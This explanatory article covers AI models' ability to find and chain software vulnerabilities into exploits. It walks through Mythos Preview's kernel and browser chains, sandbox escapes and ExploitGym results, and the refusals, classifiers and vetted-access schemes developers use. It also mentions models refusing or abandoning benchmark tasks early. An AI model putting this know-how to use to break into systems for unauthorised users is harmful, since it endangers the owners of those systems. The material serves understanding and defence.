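# Offensive cyber capability of AI models and how developers limit its misuse

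## What are vulnerabilities, exploits and refusals?

The offensive cyber capability of an AI model is its ability to find flaws in software and use them to break into computers. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which have become better at breaking software as they have become better at writing it. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic, which makes Claude, never explicitly trained this model to attack software. The ability came with general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

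Developers want their models to help people repair security flaws but not break into systems. They therefore have their models refuse some security requests and carry out others only for vetted users, and they withhold some models from general release. Most of the terms they use to explain these rules come from computer security, and the quickest way to learn them is through an invented example.

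### From a flaw to an intrusion

An accounting firm keeps its clients' documents on one machine, where a file-server program sends them over the network to staff who log in. The program copies the name a visitor types at the login into a block of memory that holds a fixed number of characters. The programmer forgot to check the name's length, so a name that is too long overwrites whatever is stored next to the block.

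The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its security rules should prevent. Official usage is broader. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*. Many of them also cover weak procedures and controls, and one is simply "the inability to withstand adversity".

The firm has not been harmed so far. A vulnerability is "not yet an attack" (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). *ExploitGym*, the paper that makes this distinction, tests whether AI agents can turn a vulnerability into an attack. If a stranger sends the server a very long name full of nonsense, the program crashes, and staff cannot open their documents until somebody restarts it. If the stranger works out what to put in the name, the program runs commands of the stranger's choosing. That input is an exploit, meaning code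 or input that uses a vulnerability to gain a concrete effect.

Some vulnerabilities may never lead to a working exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe a 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, a software library that many online services use to handle video. The flaw lets an attacker write a few bytes where none should go, but they think it would be hard to exploit.

Exploiting a flaw is difficult partly because one flaw usually lets an attacker do very little. The over-long name only lets the stranger overwrite one small piece of memory. Security researchers call a single forbidden action of this sort an exploit primitive. The firm's operating system also puts programs in a different, random place in memory each time they start, so the stranger doesn't know what they are overwriting. This is a mitigation, a built-in defence that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without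 removing it. To get past it, the stranger may need a second flaw that reveals where things are in memory, and the two together form an exploit chain.

Mitigations have gaps, and it can take an attempted attack to find them. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in a file server that is part of the free operating system FreeBSD. Anyone who could reach the server over the internet could use the flaw to take full control of the machine without logging in. Someone reading the source code might well have judged the flaw harmless, because FreeBSD has a defence against this kind of overflow, but the defence did not cover that piece of code. Mythos Preview found the flaw and wrote the exploit with no human help after the first request.

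The danger of a flaw also depends on who knows about it. While the maker of the accounting firm's server does not know about the missing length check, the flaw is a zero-day, and there is no fix to install. Once the maker publishes the flaw along with an update, it becomes an N-day, which is publicly known but still exploitable on every machine whose owner has not installed the update. Carlini and colleagues think N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because the update shows attackers where to look. Owners who are slow to update are then protected only for as long as an attacker needs to turn the update into an exploit.

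Suppose the firm is slow, and the stranger gets in. The stranger's commands now run with the rights of the file-server program, which can read the shared documents and do little else. The next move is privilege escalation, or gaining more rights on a machine. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, notes that attackers can often enter and explore a network without special rights but need higher ones to reach their objective. On the firm's server the stranger uses a wrongly configured setting to become administrator. (In the FreeBSD case this step fell away, because the exploit gave full control at once.)

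As administrator, the stranger finds a saved password for the machine that holds the firm's backups, and logs in there. Moving from one machine to others on the same network is called lateral movement, and it doesn't always require a second exploit. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, notes that attackers may use genuine logins and the network's own tools, which may be stealthier than bringing their own. The stranger now has both the clients' documents and their only backups.

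### What an agent adds to a chat model

A chat model only produces text, so someone who asks one about the file server gets an opinion on the code and perhaps a draft exploit, then has to run the draft, copy the error message back into the chat and ask again. An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop, reads the results and chooses its next step, so it runs and revises the draft itself.

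Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet access. They started the model there with a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed what might be wrong, and ran the program to check, adding debugging code where that helped. It repeated this as often as necessary, then reported either that it had found no flaw or that it had found one, with steps to reproduce it and an input that demonstrated it. A fresh copy of the model then received the report and checked whether the flaw was real and significant.

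Trial and error is especially useful here because a computer can check many of the guesses. Standard testing tools reliably detect when a program accesses memory it should not. Carlini and colleagues reported to Firefox's makers 112 flaws that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found this way, and all 112 were real. The researchers say they have no such near-perfect check for other kinds of flaws. If a login page lets in a visitor who never gave a password, nothing crashes, and recognizing the flaw requires knowing what the page was supposed to do.

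The loop also lets an agent keep working for a long time without supervision. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5 called the model about 257 times on average, over about 50 minutes, in the runs where it produced a working exploit. According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening to find a flaw that would let them run commands on a remote machine, and they had a complete exploit in the morning.

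### One request from two senders

Before the break-in at the accounting firm, the administrator has read the maker's notice about the flaw. To install the update, she has to take the server down in the middle of tax season. She wants to know whether the flaw would only cause an occasional crash or could let an attacker in, so she writes to an AI agent, "Prove that the flaw in this file server can be exploited."

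Defenders can sensibly ask for a working exploit. According to Wang and colleagues, it helps them judge how severe a flaw is, decide which updates to install first and check whether their mitigations hold. The severity of the FreeBSD flaw, for example, was hard to judge without an exploit because the flaw looked harmless on paper.

The stranger, who has come across the server's address, can send the same sentence, and the exploit written in response would be the same. The only difference is that the administrator is authorised to test this server and the stranger is not. People in the field call such a capability dual use, meaning that it is useful for both defence and attack. In an account of the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who does the work and "under what authorization". Even milder requests have this problem.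 OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from someone about to fix the code or attack it.

The administrator could add that she owns the server, but the stranger could make the same claim. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes setting stated intent aside and judging a request by its technical substance, weighing what it offers an attacker against what it offers a defender. This rule should be harder to get around by lying. But because the administrator's and the stranger's requests are identical in substance, the rule has to allow both or refuse both. A developer who wants to treat them differently needs information from outside the request.

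OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same prompt on two kinds of account. The user asks for a working exploit for an already published flaw. On an ordinary account, the user gets either a notice that the chat has raised a possible cybersecurity risk or a reply in which the model declines and offers something safer, such as a tool that checks for affected versions. Both are refusals, meaning that the request is not carried out, whether the model declines it or a separate system blocks it. On a vetted account, the model provides the exploit with instructions.

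OpenAI chose this example to explain its own programme, so it shows how the programme is meant to work but is little evidence of how reliably it does. Vetting also cannot rule out misuse, because an account holder may be who she claims to be and still aim the exploit at somebody else's server. OpenAI writes that wider access will depend on knowing with more confidence who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

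### Where a developer can step in

A developer can intervene at four points. First, it can train the model to decline plainly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords and other credentials, an example from OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. Second, it can use a classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Each developer decides for itself what to block. Third, it can give some users more access. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and the scheme described in OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* relax the refusals for security professionals who have passed a check. Fourth, it can review past activity for signs of abuse and may warn, restrict or ban the account responsible, as OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes.

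A developer can also reroute a risky request instead of blocking it. In early 2026 OpenAI passed such requests to an older model with weaker cyber skills, and it warned developers that this might also happen to legitimate work or work unrelated to security. A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a legitimate request. A typical case would be a blocked request from the accounting firm's administrator, writing from an ordinary account.

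### From puzzles to real software

Until 2025, the usual way to measure these skills was the capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle that security professionals use in competitions. The player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Cybench* (2024), from Stanford University, collected 40 of these challenges from four professional competitions. The best models of August 2024 could complete challenges without hints that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes.

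OpenAI says that puzzles of this kind test isolated skills along predetermined attack paths and miss the planning and adaptation that a real campaign requires. In April 2025 it added a test on a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which the model has to carry out an attack from start to finish, and it added more scenarios over the rest of the year.

In November 2025 OpenAI still rated its newest coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, below "High" in cybersecurity, a level at which the company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. It expected models to reach that level soon. On 5 February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI did this as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests, and OpenAI concluded that it could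 not rule out the "High" level. However, the model solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios from Irregular, an outside security lab.

Two months later, on 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected industry partners and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software before similar models became widely available. Carlini and colleagues reported that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because more than 99 per cent of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic therefore withheld the details. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, gave some independent support. It reported continued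 improvement on capture-the-flag challenges and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

By then, many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to their maximum score, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Carlini and colleagues had turned to zero-days partly because older tests were nearing this limit, and partly because a model cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (August 2026) still describes capture-the-flag as a central testbed, but warns that a model may get a flag by recalling a published solution or by guessing. The cyber results Anthropic reported when it presented Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 included tests on the Firefox browser, on a large collection of open-source projects and on ExploitGym, all of which use flaws in real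 software.

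## How does an AI agent combine several weaknesses into one attack?

One flaw in a modern operating system or web browser is usually of little use to an attacker, because mitigations limit what any one flaw allows. To get further, the attacker has to find several flaws and combine them. Until recently only a few skilled experts could find and exploit such flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the programme giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

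### Why one flaw is seldom enough

The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers. It controls the machine and prevents users from reading or changing each other's files. An ordinary user who could change the right record in the kernel's memory would become an administrator.

Linux loads the kernel at a random place in memory, as the accounting firm's system did with its programs. A flaw that only allows writing to kernel memory is therefore what Carlini and colleagues call "blind", because the user doesn't know where to write. A flaw that only allows reading doesn't help much, because reading changes nothing. With both flaws, the user can read where the kernel is and then overwrite the record that decides their rights.

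In one of its attacks on Linux, Mythos Preview combined three flaws. The first revealed the kernel's location in memory, the second let the model read an important record, and the third let it write to memory that the kernel had already released. The model arranged for a new record to occupy that memory, then used the third flaw to change the record and gain administrator rights.

Carlini and colleagues describe another chain more fully, because Linux's developers had fixed its flaws more than a year earlier. The first flaw let the model read kernel memory, but a further mitigation blocked much of what it needed to read. The model found areas that this mitigation left open. From these it learned where the kernel was, and then the address of a block of memory whose contents it could control. Reading memory could not give the model more rights, so it put a copy of the administrator's credentials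 in that block and exploited a second flaw to make the kernel use them. The attack took less than a day to develop and cost under $2,000.

A single vulnerability can itself depend on two mistakes. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine over the network. When an OpenBSD machine sends data, it keeps a list of the pieces that the other side has not yet confirmed. The first mistake was that the code did not check one of the numbers in a confirmation, which is normally harmless. The second could crash the machine, but only if that same number was both below one limit and above a higher one, which seems impossible. The missing check made it possible by letting an attacker send a number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic wrapped around and both comparisons came out true.

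### How the agent looks for the pieces

To search a program for flaws, Carlini and colleagues first have the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting one. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads data from the internet or checks logins might get a 5. They then start many copies of the agent, each on a different file, beginning with the highest ratings. Using different files makes it less likely that hundreds of copies report the same flaw.

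Each copy then guesses at a flaw in its file and runs the program to check. The last agent checks the reports and also throws out real flaws that would affect almost nobody.

Most of this effort produces nothing useful. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced the crash described above and several dozen other findings. The run that found the crash cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. A search like this is practical only if a computer can filter out the failures, because no team of experts could read a thousand doubtful reports for every program.

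A computer can test for a memory flaw by detecting a forbidden memory access. Testing an exploit is equally simple, because an ordinary user runs it and either becomes administrator or doesn't. The test works even if nobody understands the exploit. Carlini and colleagues are very confident that the two Linux exploits they published work, because running them gives full control of the machine. They are less confident in their explanation of how the exploits work, although they spent several days checking it.

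Each step in a chained attack can be tested separately. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that divides an attack on a browser component into 16 capabilities, such as reading memory or running code, and checks each one automatically. For the more advanced capabilities, it repeats the exploit with the memory arranged differently, so an exploit that relies on a remembered address fails. The benchmark uses these checks for scoring, but an agent that had similar checks while it worked would know which step was still missing.

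The loop is less reliable where the answer depends on judgement. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) shows that by 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. The firms agreed exactly with Claude's severity rating in 88 per cent of the cases compared. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports a wider gap between Claude and the people who maintain the software. Of the findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3 per cent. Garrity, who works for a company that sells vulnerability data, also recalls that the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, received five findings and could confirm only one as a vulnerability.

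Anthropic's explanation is that maintainers often apply their own project's rules, which Claude cannot see. This is plausible, but it also means that an agent can prove that a program misbehaves without knowing how much that matters. An attacker needs that judgement less, because a flaw clearly matters if exploiting it opens the target machine.

### What Mythos Preview achieved

Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel. Each attack starts from an ordinary user's account on the machine.

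Carlini and colleagues also gave the model a list of 100 known flaws from 2024 and 2025, from which it selected 40 as potentially exploitable. It then tried to write an exploit for each, combining it with other flaws where necessary, and more than half of the attempts succeeded. The model may have remembered some of these flaws, and in a few cases it referred to published instructions. The researchers reply that it wrote equally sophisticated exploits for new flaws, though most of those remain unpublished. The two exploits in the post also need a permission that most well-secured machines do not give to ordinary users.

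The longest chains were in web browsers. A browser runs each web page's code in a sandbox, a closed-off area meant to contain an attacker who takes over the page. According to the post, Mythos Preview produced an exploit that joined four flaws and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In the more detailed account of the browser work, the model found the reading and writing flaws in several browsers and joined them by itself, and researchers then worked with it to take the attacks further. One result was a web page that let its owner write to the operating system's kernel on any visitor's computer. None of the browser flaws had a fix at the time, so the post gives no details that an outsider could test.

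The takeover of the FreeBSD file server needed no human help, but it is weak evidence of chaining because it used only one memory flaw. FreeBSD did not load its kernel at a random place in memory, so the model did not need a second flaw to find it. The model still had to supply an identifier that the server required, which it worked out from details the server gives to anyone who asks. The attack was also too long for the available space, so the model sent it in six parts. The flaw has a public record, so outsiders can check it. Carlini and colleagues add that an independent research company exploited the same flaw with the older Claude Opus 4.6, but that model needed human guidance.

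Another possible chain in FreeBSD is better documented. Anthropic lists two other flaws in the system as a single finding, under a title that joins them with a plus sign and says they lead from an ordinary account to higher privileges. The FreeBSD Project confirmed the flaws on 21 April 2026 in two notices, *Kernel use-after-free bug in the TIOCNOTTY handler* (2026) and *Missing large page handling in pmap_pkru_update_range()* (2026), which both credit "Nicholas Carlini using Claude". However, the first notice says that a malicious program can use the first flaw to give itself full control, and does not mention the second. The notices don't establish whether the attack needed both flaws, or how Carlini and Claude divided the work.

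### Where it failed

Mythos Preview also found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, without an account on the machine. It could not turn any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute the failure to the kernel's layers of defence. The attacker's position probably matters too, since someone with an account can run programs on the machine and prepare its memory, while an outsider can only send messages and read the replies.

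In the other reported failure, Mythos Preview found a flaw in a virtual-machine monitor, the program that lets a cloud provider run several customers' systems on one computer and keeps them apart. The flaw let one customer's system write to the host computer's memory. An attacker could easily use it to crash the host and might be able to combine it with other flaws in a larger attack, but the model did not produce a working exploit.

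Carlini and colleagues did not name the program. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, later thanked Anthropic for reporting a similar flaw in a virtual-machine monitor called Firecracker. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, running code on the host through this flaw requires further conditions, such as particular settings. That would fit the model's difficulty, but it does not prove that the two flaws are the same.

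### OpenAI's two browser flaws

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reported a chain. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The company found them with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model trained for security research and available to vetted users.

The first flaw came from a missing safety check and let an attacker read and overwrite memory belonging to other parts of a web page, but only within V8's own sandbox. Cheng and colleagues explain that this sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's objects, so that a flaw in V8 does not let an attacker deeper into the browser. The second flaw let the attacker escape this sandbox and run their own code. Chrome's outer sandbox would still separate the attacker from the rest of the computer, so a full takeover would require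 at least one more flaw.

OpenAI says its researchers validated the findings and reported them to Google, which fixed the first flaw and gave it a public identifier. OpenAI mentions no identifier for the second, so outsiders can look up only the first.

### What the published hashes prove

Anthropic published hashes for flaws that had no fix in April. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a document. Anyone who has the document can calculate the hash again, but there is no practical way to recover the document from its hash or to write a different document with the same hash.

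Once Anthropic publishes a document, readers can use the hash to confirm that the company had that same document when it published the hash. They cannot tell from the hash whether the document describes a real flaw or a working exploit, or how much of the work a person did. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files could be empty. The researchers promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw, but in July 2026 the post still showed only the hashes.

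The dashboard uses a different kind of hash, so a reader cannot look up the April hashes there. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hashed document contains a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the file that demonstrates it. Once Anthropic reveals a finding, an outsider can make a more useful check by comparing the document with its hash and then trying the steps. The date beside each hash is less reliable, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the hash appeared.

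So far, outsiders can check only a small part of the total. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to maintainers by 2 November 2026, it knew of fixes for 629. Garrity had earlier found 421 fixed findings on the dashboard but 202 in the detailed list. The mismatch could be poor bookkeeping, but it makes the headline numbers weaker evidence than the individual cases.

There is also some doubt about how new the ability is. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. The article does not distinguish between finding individual flaws and combining several into an attack, and Anthropic bases its claim of a large advance mainly on combining them.

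### From one machine to a network

An exploit chain combines flaws in one machine's software to give the attacker more rights on that machine. An attack on a whole organisation follows a path across several machines, and an entire exploit chain can be a single step on that path. At the accounting firm, only the break-in needed an exploit. The later steps relied on a wrong setting and a saved password.

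To build a chain, an agent can install the target's software on a separate machine and crash it repeatedly in private. An outsider cannot easily copy a firm's whole network, including its passwords and configuration mistakes, so more of the trial and error in a network attack happens on the real machines.

Retrying failed steps makes a long attack much more likely to succeed. Suppose, using invented success rates, that an attack has 32 steps, all of which must work, and each works 90 per cent of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 3.4 per cent of the time (0.9³²). If the agent can retry each failed step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 1 per cent of the time (10 per cent of 10 per cent). The whole attack then succeeds about 72 per cent of the time (0.99³²).

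The number of steps comes from The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that GPT-5.6 Sol completed in 7 of 10 attempts, according to OpenAI. Nobody measured the 90 per cent figure, so it is a coincidence that this result is close to 72 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, that the agent notices every failure, and that no defender reacts. The table, which also uses invented rates, shows how the result changes when one of these assumptions fails.

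| Situation | Each step works | All 32 steps work |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per step | 90% | 3.4% |
| One retry, all assumptions hold | 99% | 72% |
| One retry, but 5% of steps can never work | 94.7% | 18% |
| One retry, but the agent misses half of its failures | 94.5% | 16% |
| One retry, but each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack | 97.2% | 40% |

Retrying a step does not help if every attempt fails for the same reason, for example because the owner has already fixed the flaw that the step relies on. If 5 per cent of steps are impossible in this way, even unlimited retries raise the whole attack's chance of success only to about 19 per cent. Dependence can also help the attacker, when success at one step makes success at the others more likely. If every step worked in nine networks out of ten and failed in the tenth, each step would still work 90 per cent of the time across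 all ten, but the whole attack would succeed in nine of them.

An agent that doesn't notice a failure has no reason to retry. Crashes and refused logins are obvious, but an agent may also make less visible mistakes, such as copying the wrong file or assuming it has permissions it lacks, and then base many later steps on them.

The last assumption is the least realistic on a live network, because a failed attempt can alert the defender. Cheng and colleagues note that an attacker may get only one chance to use an exploit, which is why buyers of exploits care about reliability. They report that Mythos Preview wrote an almost perfectly reliable exploit for a known V8 flaw, whereas the published exploits for that flaw depended on luck. An agent can thus do most of its retrying beforehand, on its own copy of the software, and then attack with an exploit that works the first time.

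### Tedious defences and hard barriers

Carlini and colleagues think that mitigations that make an attack tedious but not impossible may become considerably weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers. They expect hard barriers to remain important. Their examples are the random placement of the kernel in memory and the rule that a program cannot run code from memory it can also write to.

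Repeated attempts could make a tedious defence less effective against an AI agent than against a person. If the defence lets one attempt in a hundred through, an agent that makes 300 independent attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A person might give up long before making that many. Retrying does not help against a hard barrier, where no attempt can succeed.

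The case studies support a weaker version of the claim about hard barriers. A hard barrier forces the attacker to find another flaw, but this becomes easier as models get better at finding flaws. A single memory flaw was enough to break into FreeBSD, which lacked random placement. The Linux kernel had random placement, and Mythos Preview used another flaw to get past it. Carlini and colleagues also report a case in which the kernel itself revealed one of its addresses. V8's sandbox is a similar barrier, and the second flaw in OpenAI's case provided a way out of it. In the benchmark that Cheng and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview escaped that sandbox in more than half of the test cases, while the other models could not do so reliably.

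The failure to exploit Linux over the network is the best evidence that defences can work. It is unclear which kind of defence was responsible, because Carlini and colleagues credit the kernel's layers of defence as a whole.

The evidence for the claim about tedious defences is mostly examples. In the two-flaw Linux chain, the model got around a mitigation that blocked much of what it tried to read. Professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. Neither observation isolates the effect of a tedious defence. Researchers would need to give people and agents the same target with the defence on and off, then compare how much each group's success rate changed. ExploitGym lets testers switch some mitigations on and off, but the two that Cheng and colleagues name, random placement in Linux and V8's sandbox, are both hard barriers.

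Tedious defences may also remain more useful on a live network than on an attacker's own copy. In the earlier example of a step that works once in a hundred attempts, suppose each failure carries a 1 per cent risk that the defender notices and throws the attacker out. The agent then has only about a 50 per cent chance of success, however long it keeps trying.

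## How often do models turn a known flaw into a working exploit?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose which of their successes to describe, so their case studies cannot show how often an agent succeeds. Benchmarks test every model on the same flaws and count the working exploits. The largest of them, ExploitGym, contains 898 flaws. When Wang and colleagues published it in May 2026, the best model, Mythos Preview, exploited 157 of the flaws, or 17 per cent, with the main mitigations off. In November OpenAI reported 48.5 per cent for a newer model, but may have run the test differently.

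Triggering a flaw is much easier than exploiting it. The CyberGym benchmark measures whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8 per cent on it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. On ExploitGym, which takes many of its flaws from CyberGym, the same model exploited only 13 per cent.

### How ExploitGym works

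All 898 flaws come from real software, whose makers had fixed each one before the researchers included it. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs and software libraries, such as FFmpeg, 185 are in Chrome's V8 component, and 193 are in the Linux kernel.

For each flaw, the agent receives the program and its source code, instructions for building and starting it, a short description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The researchers normally hold back the fix, which would show exactly where the mistake is. In the accounting firm example, the agent would start with the overlong name that crashes the file server and would have to turn it into one that makes the server run commands.

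The agent can experiment on its own copy of the program before attacking a separate target, which it can reset at any time. It can download standard software packages but cannot search the web for a published exploit.

The target contains a flag that the benchmark generates for the test, and the agent has no permission to read it. An agent that submits the correct flag must therefore have run code with rights it was not supposed to have. It cannot have learned the flag in training, as it might have with an old capture-the-flag puzzle.

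A run counts as a success only if the agent captured the flag by exploiting the intended flaw, because it may have used a different and easier one. Another AI agent, the judge, reads the record of the run and decides whether it meets this test. Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 runs. A judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, and one running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both of its errors, the Claude judge accepted an exploit that had used the wrong flaw.

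Normally both judges score a run and people settle any disagreement, but only the Claude judge scored the runs by Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The Claude judge accepted 2 of the 28 runs it should have rejected. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to change the ranking.

Each agent had one attempt at each flaw and up to two hours to complete it. The researchers had special access with the developers' safety filters turned off, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer would get.

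### The results of May 2026

The table shows how many flaws each model exploited. The last column shows how many it could still exploit with the mitigations on.

| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) | Mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
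| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mythos Preview exploited about a fifth of the flaws in ordinary programs and in V8, but only 6 per cent of those in the kernel. Only Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exploited more than one kernel flaw. Wang and colleagues say the kernel is harder because other running programs use the same memory and make its layout hard to predict, many flaws depend on exact timing, and a crash leaves the agent with little information about what went wrong.

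The input an agent receives may be far from a working exploit. In one V8 run, GPT-5.4 started with five lines of code that crashed only a version of V8 meant for developers and caused a harmless error in the normal version. The model worked out the cause and changed the code until the normal version read memory it should not have. It used this to learn where things were in memory, then became able to read any address, and finally redirected V8 to a program that displays the flag. It could not repeat this with the mitigations on.

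Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 nearly disappears if any route to the flag counts, with 226 flags captured to GPT-5.5's 210. When an agent used a flaw other than the one it was given, it had usually found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the given one. In a few runs, the agent decided the given flaw could not lead to an exploit and searched the program for another.

The number of flags is a better measure of the danger than the count of intended exploits, because an attacker does not care which flaw gives access to the machine. A defender who wants to know how serious one particular flaw is needs the count of intended exploits. The number of flags may also be too high, because the benchmark uses old versions of software and an agent may remember other flaws in them.

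A model can score low for reasons other than a lack of skill. Claude Opus 4.7 is newer than Opus 4.6 but exploited fewer flaws, and the records show that it often stopped early because it concluded that the flaw was not exploitable. Its runs averaged 14 minutes, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the tasks even without the external filters, because the refusals it learned in training remained.

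The time limit also held some models back. In a separate test with six hours per flaw, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after 30 minutes, while Mythos Preview kept producing new exploits well past two hours. With these longer runs included, the agents together exploited 239 different flaws.

Failed attempts account for most of the cost. GPT-5.5 cost an estimated $34.55 per flaw on average, or about $31,000 for the whole benchmark. It produced 120 working exploits, which works out to about $260 each.

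### What the mitigations prevented

The researchers turned on random placement in memory for ordinary programs, V8 and the kernel. For ordinary programs, they also turned on stack canaries, which are secret values that a program checks to detect whether its memory has been overwritten. For V8 they added its own sandbox, and for the kernel they added a rule that keeps ordinary users away from some of its functions.

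With these mitigations on, Mythos Preview repeated 45 of its 157 exploits and GPT-5.5 repeated 21 of its 120. Across all models, protection was weakest in the kernel, where 12 of 36 exploits still worked, compared with 20 of 87 in V8 and 37 of 246 in ordinary programs. Mythos Preview did best in V8, where it repeated 17 of 38. Agents escaped V8's sandbox using techniques that security researchers had already published.

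The comparison probably makes the mitigations look somewhat more effective than they are, because the researchers repeated only the tasks that an agent had already solved. An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time by bad luck, even if nothing has changed. The researchers did not retry the tasks it had failed, although it might have solved a few of them. Testing all 898 flaws several times in both settings would remove this problem but cost far more.

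The paper also reports only the combined effect of the mitigations, so it cannot show whether agents are especially good at getting past tedious defences, as Carlini and colleagues expect.

### OpenAI's later scores

Since May, OpenAI has published several higher ExploitGym scores for its own models. In June, *Daybreak* (2026) announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a security model for vetted defenders. The general model GPT-6 Astra followed in September, and on 5 November *GPT‑6 Cyber* presented a version for security research.

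The scores do not form a single series, because the conditions differ or are unclear.

| Model | Score | Published | Time limit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | May | Two hours | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 17.5% | May | Two hours | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.95% | June | Unclear | OpenAI, through Machine Heart |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 39.5% | June | Unclear | OpenAI, through Machine Heart |
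| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | September | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | September | None | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 32.1% | November | Unclear | OpenAI, through Help Net Security |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 48.5% | November | Unclear | OpenAI, through Help Net Security |

GPT-5.5's score in June was almost double that in May. The June figures come from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. A longer time limit could explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36 per cent of the flaws in May. OpenAI may also have counted every captured flag. By that measure, GPT-5.5 would have scored 23.4 per cent in May, which is close to the June figure.

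GPT-5.6-Cyber has a lower score than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber, which is another sign that the conditions changed. The newer model may be worse at writing exploits, but a change in the test seems at least as likely.

Comparisons within one announcement are more reliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 30.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.4 per cent for Astra. OpenAI tested both without a six-hour limit and says that removing it made little difference because the models work quickly. The same table lists 30.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but according to a footnote, that score belongs to Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards.

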